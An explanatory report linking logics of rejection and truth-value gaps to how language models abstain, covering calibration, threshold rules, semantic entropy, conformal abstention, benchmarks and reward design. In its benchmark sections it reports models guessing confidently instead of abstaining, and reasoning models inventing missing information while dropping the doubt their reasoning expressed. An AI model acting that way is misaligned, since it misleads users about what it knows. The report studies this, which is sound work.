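Smiley also had a use for the extra rules that Frege wanted to avoid. In the 1940s, Rudolf Carnap had noticed that the classical rules of inference don't determine the classical truth tables. Suppose we call only logical truths "true". Every classically valid argument still leads from truths to truths, because whatever follows from logical truths is a logical truth. But neither "There will be a sea battle" nor its negation is true on this interpretation, while "There will be a sea battle or there will not" is true. This is very close to Aristotle's position, and the rules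 for assertions don't exclude it.

Smiley's rules exclude Carnap's interpretation because they let anyone who rejects p assert not p, and vice versa. On that interpretation, it would be correct to reject "There will be a sea battle", since the sentence isn't true, but incorrect to assert its negation.

This won't persuade someone who believes in truth-value gaps, who will object to the rule that leads from rejecting p to asserting not p. Even if Smiley is right that these are two acts, under his rules a speaker who performs either one is committed to the other.

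### Weak rejection

Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder study a less committal kind of rejection in "Weak Rejection" (2017). In an example from Paul Grice, one person says that either Wilson or Heath will be the next prime minister, and another disagrees, saying that it will be Wilson or Thorpe. The second speaker has rejected the first prediction but hasn't asserted its negation, which would rule out Wilson.

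A weak rejection of p expresses only that the speaker won't commit to p, but we can still reason with it. Someone who accepts "If the fleet sails, there will be a battle" and weakly rejects "There will be a battle" must also weakly reject "The fleet will sail", but can't conclude that the fleet will stay in port.

In epistemic logic, if □p means that the speaker is committed to p, asserting p corresponds to □p and weakly rejecting p corresponds to ¬□p. Weakly rejecting both p and its negation gives ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p, which has the same form as the formula for a claim that the speaker can't judge either way. Incurvati and Schlöder proved that adding weak rejection leaves the logic of assertions classical. So a speaker can weakly reject both p and not p without a third truth value.

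They accept that people normally hear "no" in the stronger sense. If a user says that the war will end this year and a chatbot just answers "No", the user will probably take this as a prediction that the war will continue. It is safer for the chatbot to say "I wouldn't say that, because the talks have only just begun."

### Łukasiewicz's sign for "I reject"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Łukasiewicz's 1921 paper "Two-Valued Logic" uses ⊢ for "I assert" and ⊣ for "I reject". He begins by asserting 1 and rejecting 0. He then gives the truth table for "if" in the same way, asserting 0 → 0, 0 → 1 and 1 → 1 and rejecting 1 → 0. His teacher, Kazimierz Twardowski, was a disciple of Franz Brentano, who had treated affirming and denying as two basic kinds of judgement. Łukasiewicz intended the paper as the first part of a book on three-valued logic, but never finished the book.

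In 1921, Łukasiewicz treated rejecting a sentence as calling it false. In his modal system of 1953, rejection means less, because he rejects formulas containing letters that stand for any sentence. For instance, he rejects "If possibly p, then p" but doesn't assert its negation, since the conditional is true whenever p is true. One of his rules is to reject any formula that has a rejected instance, so he has to reject both plain p, because 0 is an instance of it, and "not p", because "not 1" is an instance of that. He is only refusing to accept either formula as a law, which has nothing to do with truth-value gaps or ignorance.

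His other rule for rejection, used in the fleet example, is that a speaker who asserts A → B and rejects B also rejects A. Speakers can reject both a sentence and its negation for several unrelated reasons, so a listener can't tell from the two rejections whether the sentence has a truth value.

### Suspended judgement

In "Suspended Judgment" (2013), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement takes more than believing neither p nor not p. Lack of belief is the simplest account of a speaker's state of mind when they turn down both, but someone who has never wondered whether a mosquito annoyed Caesar also believes neither answer, and they haven't suspended judgement. Having considered the question isn't enough either, because a phone call may have interrupted the person before they suspended judgement.

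Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is a distinct attitude. Its object is a question, as with wondering and curiosity. For example, one believes *that* there will be a battle, but suspends judgement about *whether* there will be one.

Suspending judgement on a question fits the birthday example better than assigning truth values does. "When is her birthday?" has 366 possible answers, and a person can suspend judgement on the question with a single attitude. Someone using the third value would have to assign ½ to each of 366 claims, and those values still wouldn't show that exactly one of the claims is true.

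In later work, Friedman argues that anyone who suspends judgement on a question is still looking for the answer, at least in a weak sense. The mosquito question is a hard case for this view, since historians have surely given up on it. Friedman can reply that they would still accept an answer if one turned up. Thomas Raleigh proposes instead, in "Suspending is Believing" (2021), that to suspend judgement is to believe that one can't yet tell. If so, "I don't know" comes close to stating what the speaker believes.

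On either account, a philosopher who is convinced that the sea-battle sentence has no truth value today hasn't suspended judgement about whether it has one.

### Asserting only what one knows

Timothy Williamson holds that one should assert p only if one knows p. He defended this norm in "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), and three kinds of evidence support it:

- People challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", even if the speaker said nothing about knowledge.
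- "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true.
- It seems wrong to tell the owner of a lottery ticket flatly that the ticket has lost before the result is out, even if the chance of losing is 99.9999%.

The knowledge norm leads to abstention without changing classical logic. "The stranger's birthday is 3 July" is either true or false, but a passer-by doesn't know which, and so may assert neither it nor its negation. The passer-by may still assert "It is 3 July or it isn't", which K3 forbids, because anybody can know that. The norm forbids "Her birthday isn't 3 July" even though it is about 99.7% probable. As with the lottery ticket, the speaker would have to say "It probably isn't".

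In the sea battle case, the norm forbids asserting that the prediction of a battle is neither true nor false unless one knows that it is. On almost any view, it also forbids asserting that the battle will happen, because nobody can know a prediction that isn't true, and most people would lack the evidence even if it were true.

Many philosophers think that the norm is too strict. In Matthew Weiner's counterexample (2005), also from the navy, an experienced captain predicts that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. The prediction seems proper even though the captain doesn't strictly know that it's true. Jennifer Lackey (2007) describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution because the scientific evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't know that evolution occurred, since knowing requires believing, but seems right to assert it. Lackey therefore requires only that it be reasonable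 for the speaker to believe the claim. This may suit language models better, as it's unclear whether they believe anything. The dispute hardly affects the birthday example, because a passer-by has no good reason to believe that the birthday is any particular date.

### Does "neither true nor false" contradict itself?

There is also a short argument that nobody can consistently assert a gap. Williamson uses a version of it in his book *Vagueness* (1994). Write T(p) for "p is true", and suppose that p is false exactly when its negation is true. The argument assumes that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says, so that T(p) ↔ p and T(¬p) ↔ ¬p. Then:

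1. Suppose that p is neither true nor false: ¬T(p) ∧ ¬T(¬p).
2. If p, then T(p). But not T(p), so ¬p.
3. If ¬p, then T(¬p). But not T(¬p), so ¬¬p.
4. Therefore ¬p ∧ ¬¬p, which is a contradiction.

Quine's argument for bivalence assumed excluded middle, so anyone who gives up excluded middle can reject the argument. The present argument does not use excluded middle, and even an intuitionist has to accept it.

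A defender of Ł3 can block it, and the way to do so depends on the value of "p is true" when p is ½. That value could also be ½, or it could be 0, on the grounds that a sentence valued ½ is not true. The table shows the results when p is ½.

| | T(p) is ½ | T(p) is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ T(p) | 1 | ½ |
| "p is neither true nor false" | ½ | 1 |

If T(p) is ½ when p is, then p and T(p) still have the same value, but nobody can correctly assert that p is neither true nor false, because only claims with value 1 can be correctly asserted. People who believe in such gaps could only reject both p and not p, which would sound the same as not knowing whether p is true.

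If T(p) is 0 when p is ½, they can assert the gap, but they can't assert the conditional "If p, then p is true", because its value is ½ → 0 = ½. For example, they can't assert "If there will be a sea battle tomorrow, then it is true that there will be one", which sounds almost too obvious to say. They can still infer "p is true" from p, because T(p) is 1 whenever p is 1. This is another case in which A entails B in Ł3 but A → B is not a theorem.

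There is a further problem if sentences can refer to their own truth. None of the three values fits "This sentence is not true", because if its value is 1, it ought to be 0, and if its value is ½ or 0, it ought to be 1. If T(p) instead always has the same value as p, the sentence can be ½.

Łukasiewicz seems to have wanted both entries in the table to be 1. He kept the principle that if p, then "p" is true, and he asserted without qualification that his prediction about Warsaw was neither true nor false. His tables don't allow both if "true" has the same sense in each.

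He could assert that the prediction is neither true nor false if "true" meant Tarski's "necessarily", since "necessarily p" has the value 0 when p has the value ½. But then he would only be saying that neither the prediction nor its negation is settled, and Ockham could agree with that.

The argument does not work against "I don't know". To derive a contradiction from "I know neither p nor not p" in the same way, one would need the premise that if p, then I know that p. Only an omniscient speaker could accept that premise.

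### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

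GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that the Spec's honesty rule includes both "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". A model could obey "Do not lie" by saying nothing, but "Express uncertainty" requires it to say something about itself. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it has to say "I don't know", or perhaps give a guess clearly labeled as one. The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

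In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). False premises and unsupported ones call for different responses. If a user asks when Mary stopped smoking and the model knows that she never smoked, it can say so. If it has no information about Mary, it should only weakly reject the premise, because it has no grounds for saying that she never smoked.

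OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, that models should not steer users with an agenda on contested questions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October text with its predecessor and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, so OpenAI probably still wants this. Under the new Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

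Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) as more concerned with character and virtue than with rules of action, and reports in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the honesty it asks for includes being truthful and calibrated. Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance where it matters, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model that says "I don't know" about something it knows therefore breaks this rule, as does one that bluffs. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude can write an essay in favour of capital punishment at a user's request without asserting what it says, much like Frege's actor.

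Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political and moral questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to give it while admitting that it has one, much as a civil servant might keep a personal view private. Claude then abstains without saying that it doesn't know or rejecting either side's claim.

None of these rules requires a model to call a contested claim neither true nor false. Doing so for a moral claim would mean siding with Ayer against the moral realists.

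## Abstaining by calibrated probability

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to admit uncertainty. But a model is a little uncertain about almost everything, so it needs a way to decide when it is too uncertain to answer. The standard method is to estimate the probability that its best answer is right and abstain if that probability is too low. This requires no third truth value, because the probability measures the model's confidence in a claim, and the claim itself may well be simply true or false.

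### The threshold rule

How high the probability has to be depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If the best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty c for a wrong answer is 9 points, the model should answer only if its probability p of being correct is above 9/10. With p = 0.95, answering gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average. With p = 0.8, answering loses 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 point on average. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess.

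The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and can pass doubtful ones to a person. Chow showed that, if the machine has the right probabilities, no other rule passing on the same share of characters makes fewer errors.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule gives three possible responses. With c = 9, the model asserts the claim if its probability is above 0.9, denies it if the probability is below 0.1, and abstains in between. This looks like a three-valued logic, but the middle band depends on c. If c is 3, the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so a claim with probability 0.8 moves from "abstain" to "assert", although neither the claim nor the evidence for it has changed. If c is below 1, the band disappears. (The rule also permits a flat assertion that a lottery ticket has lost, which Williamson's knowledge norm forbids.)

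### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The threshold rule can do badly when a model is not calibrated. Suppose c is 9 and a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers, but only 70 are right. Based on its confidence, its expected score is 95 − 5 × 9 = 50 points, but its actual score is 70 − 30 × 9 = −200. Abstaining on all 100 questions would have scored much higher.

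Too little confidence also lowers the score. If the model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 98 of them are right, it abstains every time and scores 0, but answering every time would have scored 98 − 2 × 9 = 80.

Calibration alone isn't enough to make the rule useful. A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With c = 9, it would abstain on every question. The rule is most useful when the probabilities are calibrated and also vary a lot between questions.

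Two common measures treat this differently. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The model that assigns 60% to everything has an error of 0.

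The Brier score is the average of (q − x)², where q is the stated confidence and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer really has probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is 0 when q = p, so a model does best by reporting p. The second term is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so the Brier score also rewards a model for telling right answers from wrong ones.

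Calibration also doesn't stop a model from guessing. A model fresh from pretraining that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but if the model generates a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a pretrained model that never makes errors can't be calibrated in their sense. They add that errors aren't inevitable for AI systems in general, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Comparing the probability with a threshold before answering prevents the birthday error.

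### Fewer answers and fewer errors

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that a system answers. For example, a calibrated model might be 99% confident in its answers to 400 of 1,000 questions, 92% confident for 200, 70% for 200 and 30% for the remaining 200. The table shows what happens as the model stops answering the least confident remaining group at each step.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of answers | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
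|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 780 | 220 | 22% | 780 | 560 | −1,200 |
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 10% | 720 | 640 | 0 |
| 60% | 580 | 20 | 3.3% | 580 | 560 | 400 |
| 40% | 396 | 4 | 1% | 396 | 392 | 360 |

The best coverage is 100% if errors carry no penalty, 80% if c is 1 and 60% if c is 9, as the threshold rule predicts. Reducing coverage from 100% to 60% removes 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones, so whether it is worthwhile depends on c. At 40% coverage the model makes hardly any errors, but it abstains too often even if c is 9.

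### Where the probability comes from

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of generating exactly that answer. That probability works best as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kalai and colleagues reprint two OpenAI charts showing that, on such questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses.

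They also explain why pretraining tends to calibrate a model. Pretraining pushes the model to give high probability to the text that occurs. If the model systematically gave its likelier outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its results, so training would make that correction. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, which doesn't guarantee calibration.

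The main difficulty with token probabilities is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model might give "3 July" a probability of 0.4, "July 3" 0.35 and "the third of July" 0.2. None of these reaches 0.9, but together they give the date a probability of 0.95.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes little compute and works even if the developer keeps the token probabilities secret. In tests of 2023 chatbots, Katherine Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, while Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had combined questioning with token probabilities in 2022. They showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability that the model gave to the word "True". Larger models were better calibrated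 on this test.

One can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed this into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which another language model can judge. "3 July" and "July 3" end up in one group.
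3. Estimate the probability P of each group and compute the entropy, which is the sum of −P × ln P over the groups.

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. Their disagreement would have been a good reason to abstain, even with only three samples.

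Semantic entropy isn't a probability of being right, so developers have to choose a cut-off using questions whose answers they know. It also can't detect errors that the model makes consistently. If the training data repeated a false birthday many times, the model may give that date every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present semantic entropy as a way to detect arbitrary errors, which would differ on another attempt.

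The last method is a probe, a small program that developers train to predict whether a model's answer is right. The probe uses the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. A probe adds little computation, and some probes work before the model has written any answer. But developers need many questions with known answers to train a probe, and it may learn patterns that hold only for those questions.

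### Conformal abstention

All of these methods can produce badly calibrated numbers, but conformal abstention gives a guarantee even then. Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to language models in 2024. They used agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score, but the method works with any score.

Suppose a developer wants the system to give a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions and has 999 questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts how many of the 999 the system would answer wrongly if it abstained whenever its score was below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off never adds wrong answers. The developer picks the lowest cut-off that gives at most 49 wrong answers.

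The guarantee is that the probability that the system answers the next question *and* gets it wrong is at most 5%. The argument is short:

1. Add the next question to the other 999, and let L be the lowest cut-off at which the system answers at most 50 of the 1,000 wrongly.
2. The developer's cut-off allows at most 49 errors among the 999, and so at most 50 among the 1,000. It is therefore at least as strict as L.
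3. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the errors at L is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. A stricter cut-off can't make this chance higher.

The third step assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 questions were equally likely to come in any order. This holds if they are independent random draws from the same source, but not if the developer used trivia questions and the users ask about tax law.

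The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because the 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of them wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee does not apply to each topic separately, so the system could make most of its errors on medical questions if it makes few elsewhere. If the confidence score is useless, the system meets the guarantee mainly by abstaining.

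### Tests that reward guessing

Models still guess even though developers have many ways to make them abstain. Kalai and colleagues complain that most tests treat a wrong answer no worse than "I don't know", which means that c is 0 on those tests. They prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. They suspected that even there, "I don't know" might score lower than a passable response with invented facts.

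*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that more tests for hallucination (confident false statements) would not solve the problem, since the ordinary tests would still outnumber them. It proposes changing the ordinary tests instead. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points and "I don't know" loses none. The penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t), which is the threshold rule solved for c. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 75% gives 3. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, apparently a slip.) Some exams for people have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

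Earlier tests of language models have also penalized wrong answers, but their instructions have usually left out the penalty. A developer then has to guess how cautious the model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will do worse under another. If the question states the penalty, the same model can adjust and do well under each one. Researchers can also check calibration without asking the model for numbers, by repeating the same questions with different stated thresholds and seeing whether its answers and abstentions change as they should.

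### Training models to abstain

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, training favours guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often worsen calibration and lead the model to give more wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

In their alternative, the model reasons about a question and then gives both an answer and a confidence q. Its reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the Brier penalty for the confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

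p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and stating q = p, so it gains nothing by giving a worse answer whose confidence is easier to get right. This training produces a confidence number, but someone still has to choose the threshold below which the model abstains.

Researchers at Meta and several universities published TruthRL in 2025. It trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Across four tests of factual knowledge, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with right-or-wrong rewards and improved a combined truthfulness score by 21.1%. By the threshold rule, a reward of −1 means c = 1, so a perfectly trained model would answer whenever it was more than 50% confident. That threshold may be fine for a quiz but not for a medical record. A 90% threshold would require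 a reward of −9 for a wrong answer, and a weak model whose answers are mostly wrong at first may then learn to abstain on everything.

Newer work has tried other rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models abstain more appropriately on incomplete questions when training rewards efficient reasoning.

### AbstentionBench

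The surprising connection between shorter reasoning and abstention fits an earlier finding. AbstentionBench, the collection of test questions by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. It includes ordinary questions, so that a model can't succeed by always abstaining, and six kinds of question that call for abstention. The report's earlier examples would fit them as follows:

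| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Did a mosquito annoy Caesar at the Rubicon? |
| False premise | When did Mary stop smoking? (She never smoked.) |
| Stale | Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis? (The training data end before November 2026.) |
| Subjective | Is capital punishment wrong? |
| Underspecified context | How much of the drug should the dog get? (Nobody has given its weight.) |
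| Underspecified intent | When did the war end? |

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the incomplete questions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. They had 20 models answer and used a smaller language model to judge whether each response abstained. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models don't mean much.

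The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and unevenly on the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Most strikingly, two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, abstained less than the models they were built from. These two, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average, and they did so even in mathematics and science, which their reasoning training had emphasized.

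Reasoning models often invented the missing information and continued. Their written steps sometimes expressed doubt, but their final answers left it out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on ordinary questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers cause this. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

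Newer models have long since superseded all the models in this study, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, so the 24% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model abstains. The likely cause remains, though, since developers still train models on problems with clear right answers.

### How current models do

The best recent comparison comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Its 3,000 questions cover subjects such as law, health and software. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining, so c is 1. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained, which differs from the share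 of its answers that are wrong.

On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, had rates of 50%. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.)

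We can use the published scores to estimate how many right and wrong answers three of these models gave per 100 questions, and how they would have scored with other penalties.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 29 |

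Each model comes first under one of the three penalties. Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, but Argon is the best choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the credit for a right one. The last column is a little unfair to Opus 5.5, which might have abstained more if the question had stated the nine-point penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

OpenAI's newer models guess even more. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, so a general lack of knowledge doesn't explain its guessing.

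OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave it a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% on launch day, according to Fortune (2026). This doesn't contradict the 50% from Artificial Analysis, because the two figures come from different tests. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't comparable with those from before October 2026.

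A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, since a model that always says "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

General rankings have started to give some credit for abstaining, a change from the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25. If it answers one more question, a right answer raises its index by about 0.05 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 0.1. So c is about 2, and the model should answer only if it is more than about 67% confident.

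The questions in AA-Omniscience have fixed answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots on civic questions whose answers can change or depend on where the user lives. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the responses to 22 of the questions in detail. One of their five criteria, transparency, included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

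Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented old information as current or failed to recognize that a policy had changed. Several described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish how often chatbots make such mistakes, but they did reveal mistakes that a test of fixed facts would miss.

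### Problems with a single threshold

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on particular topics. Suppose it is 90% confident in its answers about both football and tax, but is right 98% of the time about football and 82% about tax. If it gets the same number of questions on each, it is perfectly calibrated on average. But if a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c = 9, the model gains 80 points per 100 football questions and loses 80 per 100 tax questions. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022, when they trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, but were less well calibrated on them.

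Developers can check calibration on each topic separately if they know which topics matter and have enough questions with known answers. They can't do this for every topic users might raise, and the checks go out of date. A model that was right to be 95% confident about a benefit rate last year may be wrong today, as in Full Fact's examples.

The threshold also depends on the user's situation, which the model often doesn't know. The same question about a drug may come from a nurse or from someone writing a crossword. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but think such a penalty would be too specific to each use to build into a test.

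A single penalty for wrong answers is too simple. If a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, a wrong "yes" could be fatal, whereas a wrong "no" would only waste food, so each answer needs its own threshold. Abstaining can also do harm, for example in an emergency when the user has to act immediately. If abstaining loses a points, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c), so with c = 9 and a = 1 the model should answer when its confidence is above 80%. The model could instead state its confidence and let the user decide, but this only helps if the user understands the number.

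Finally, the probability doesn't show why the model is unsure. The model may be 50% confident that a coin will land heads, that a stranger was born in the first half of the year, or that a user who asks when the war ended means the Second World War. The threshold rule treats all three alike, although nobody can look up the coin toss, a search might find the birthday, and the best response to the question about the war is to ask which one the user means. The chatbots that gave one region's rules for the whole United Kingdom needed to add a caveat or ask where the user lived, and a more accurate probability would not have shown which of the two was right.

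## Probabilities for claims that may lack a truth value

With a threshold of 0.9, a model asserts claims with a probability of 0.9 or more, denies those at 0.1 or less, and abstains on the rest. If we write these responses as 1, 0 and ½, Łukasiewicz's tables do not reliably give the response to a longer sentence. They fail for unknown claims, as George's case showed, and also when every part of the sentence is assertible, where they had seemed safe.

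### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography containing ten statistically independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95. Each claim is above the threshold and gets the value 1, so their conjunction also gets 1 in Ł3. But the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chatbot should therefore abstain on "Everything in this biography is true", even though it may assert each claim.

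A different truth table for "and" wouldn't help. If two claims each have a probability of 0.92 and are independent, their conjunction has a probability of about 0.85, and the model should abstain on it. If the two claims are equivalent, their conjunction has a probability of 0.92, and the model may assert it.

The proof that K3 is safe assumed that the speaker is right about every claim marked 1, but a model with a threshold of 0.9 will sometimes be wrong about such claims. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise is false, so the conclusion's probability of being false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. With two premises at 0.95, that sum is 0.1, so the model can still assert the conclusion. With two premises at 0.9, it is 0.2, so the conclusion may fall below the threshold.

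Philosophers know this problem from two paradoxes. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961), a lottery has, say, 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. "This ticket will lose" has probability 0.999 for each ticket, so the threshold rule permits 1,000 assertions that can't all be true. In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), an author stands by every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%, so under the rule the author should assert each claim but deny that they are all true.

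A bigger lottery recreates the paradox at a higher threshold. Williamson's knowledge norm forbids asserting that a particular ticket will lose, but it helps less with the preface paradox, since the author may well know most of what is in the book. Kyburg's own answer was that one can accept each of several claims without accepting their conjunction.

How a chatbot should apply the threshold depends on what the user needs. It can apply the threshold to each entry in a list of ten birthdays, because each entry is useful by itself. But one wrong step spoils a ten-step proof, so the threshold should apply to the whole proof. Each step needs a probability of about 0.99 if the errors are independent.

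### What Łukasiewicz's connectives compute

The figure of 0.60 depends on the claims being independent. The chatbot might instead have taken all ten from one web page, which is either about the right person and entirely correct, or about a namesake and entirely wrong. The claims are then true or false together, and the probability that all are true is 0.95. At the other extreme, at most one claim can be wrong. The probability of an error is then ten times 5%, or 0.5, which leaves a probability of 0.5 that all ten are true.

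No arrangement can take the conjunction outside this range. For two claims with P(A) = a and P(B) = b, the limits are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because "A and B" can't be more probable than either of its parts. For the lower limit, the probability that at least one part is false is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), so the probability that both are true is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the ten claims, the lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus 9, which is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5.

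Both limits are values of formulas in Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic when A and B have the truth values a and b. The upper limit, the smaller of a and b, is the value of "A and B". The lower limit is the value of "not (if A then not B)", which by his rules is 1 − min(1, (1 − a) + (1 − b)) = max(0, a + b − 1). "Or" and the classical conditional have limits of the same kind.

| Sentence | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
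|---|---|---|
| A and B | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) |
| A or B | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |
| not A, or B | max(1 − a, b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

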